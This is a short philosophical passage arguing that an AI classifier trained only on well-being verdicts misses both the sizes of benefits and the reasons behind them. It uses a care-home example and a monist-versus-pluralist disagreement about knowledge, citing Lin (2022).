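Someone might reply that the remaining difference doesn't matter, because a system that acts on welfare needs only the verdicts. If two theories always give the same verdicts about who would be better off, and by how much, anyone who wants to make people better off would act the same way under either theory. The verdicts have to match on the size of the benefit because two theories could both imply that a medicine and a reunion with an old friend would each benefit a patient, but differ on which would help more. A classifier trained only on "better off" and "not better off" would not capture that difference, even though it affects what to do.

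When theories also agree on the amounts, the reply seems right about how to choose actions, but it leaves something out if people want reasons. Lin (2022), in *Well-being, Part 2*, describes theories of well-being as attempts to identify the features that make lives go well or badly. A daughter who asks why a care home moved her father to another room may want to know what makes his life better there, and she wouldn't learn that from hearing that the classifier gave the new room a higher score.

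The reply is also less secure in practice, because nobody can check every possible case. The two philosophers agree only as long as every informed person would want knowledge. If some informed people turned out not to care about it at all, the monist would have to say that knowledge doesn't make those people better off, while the pluralist could still say it does. A classifier trained on the verdicts they used to share wouldn't help us decide which of them to follow.
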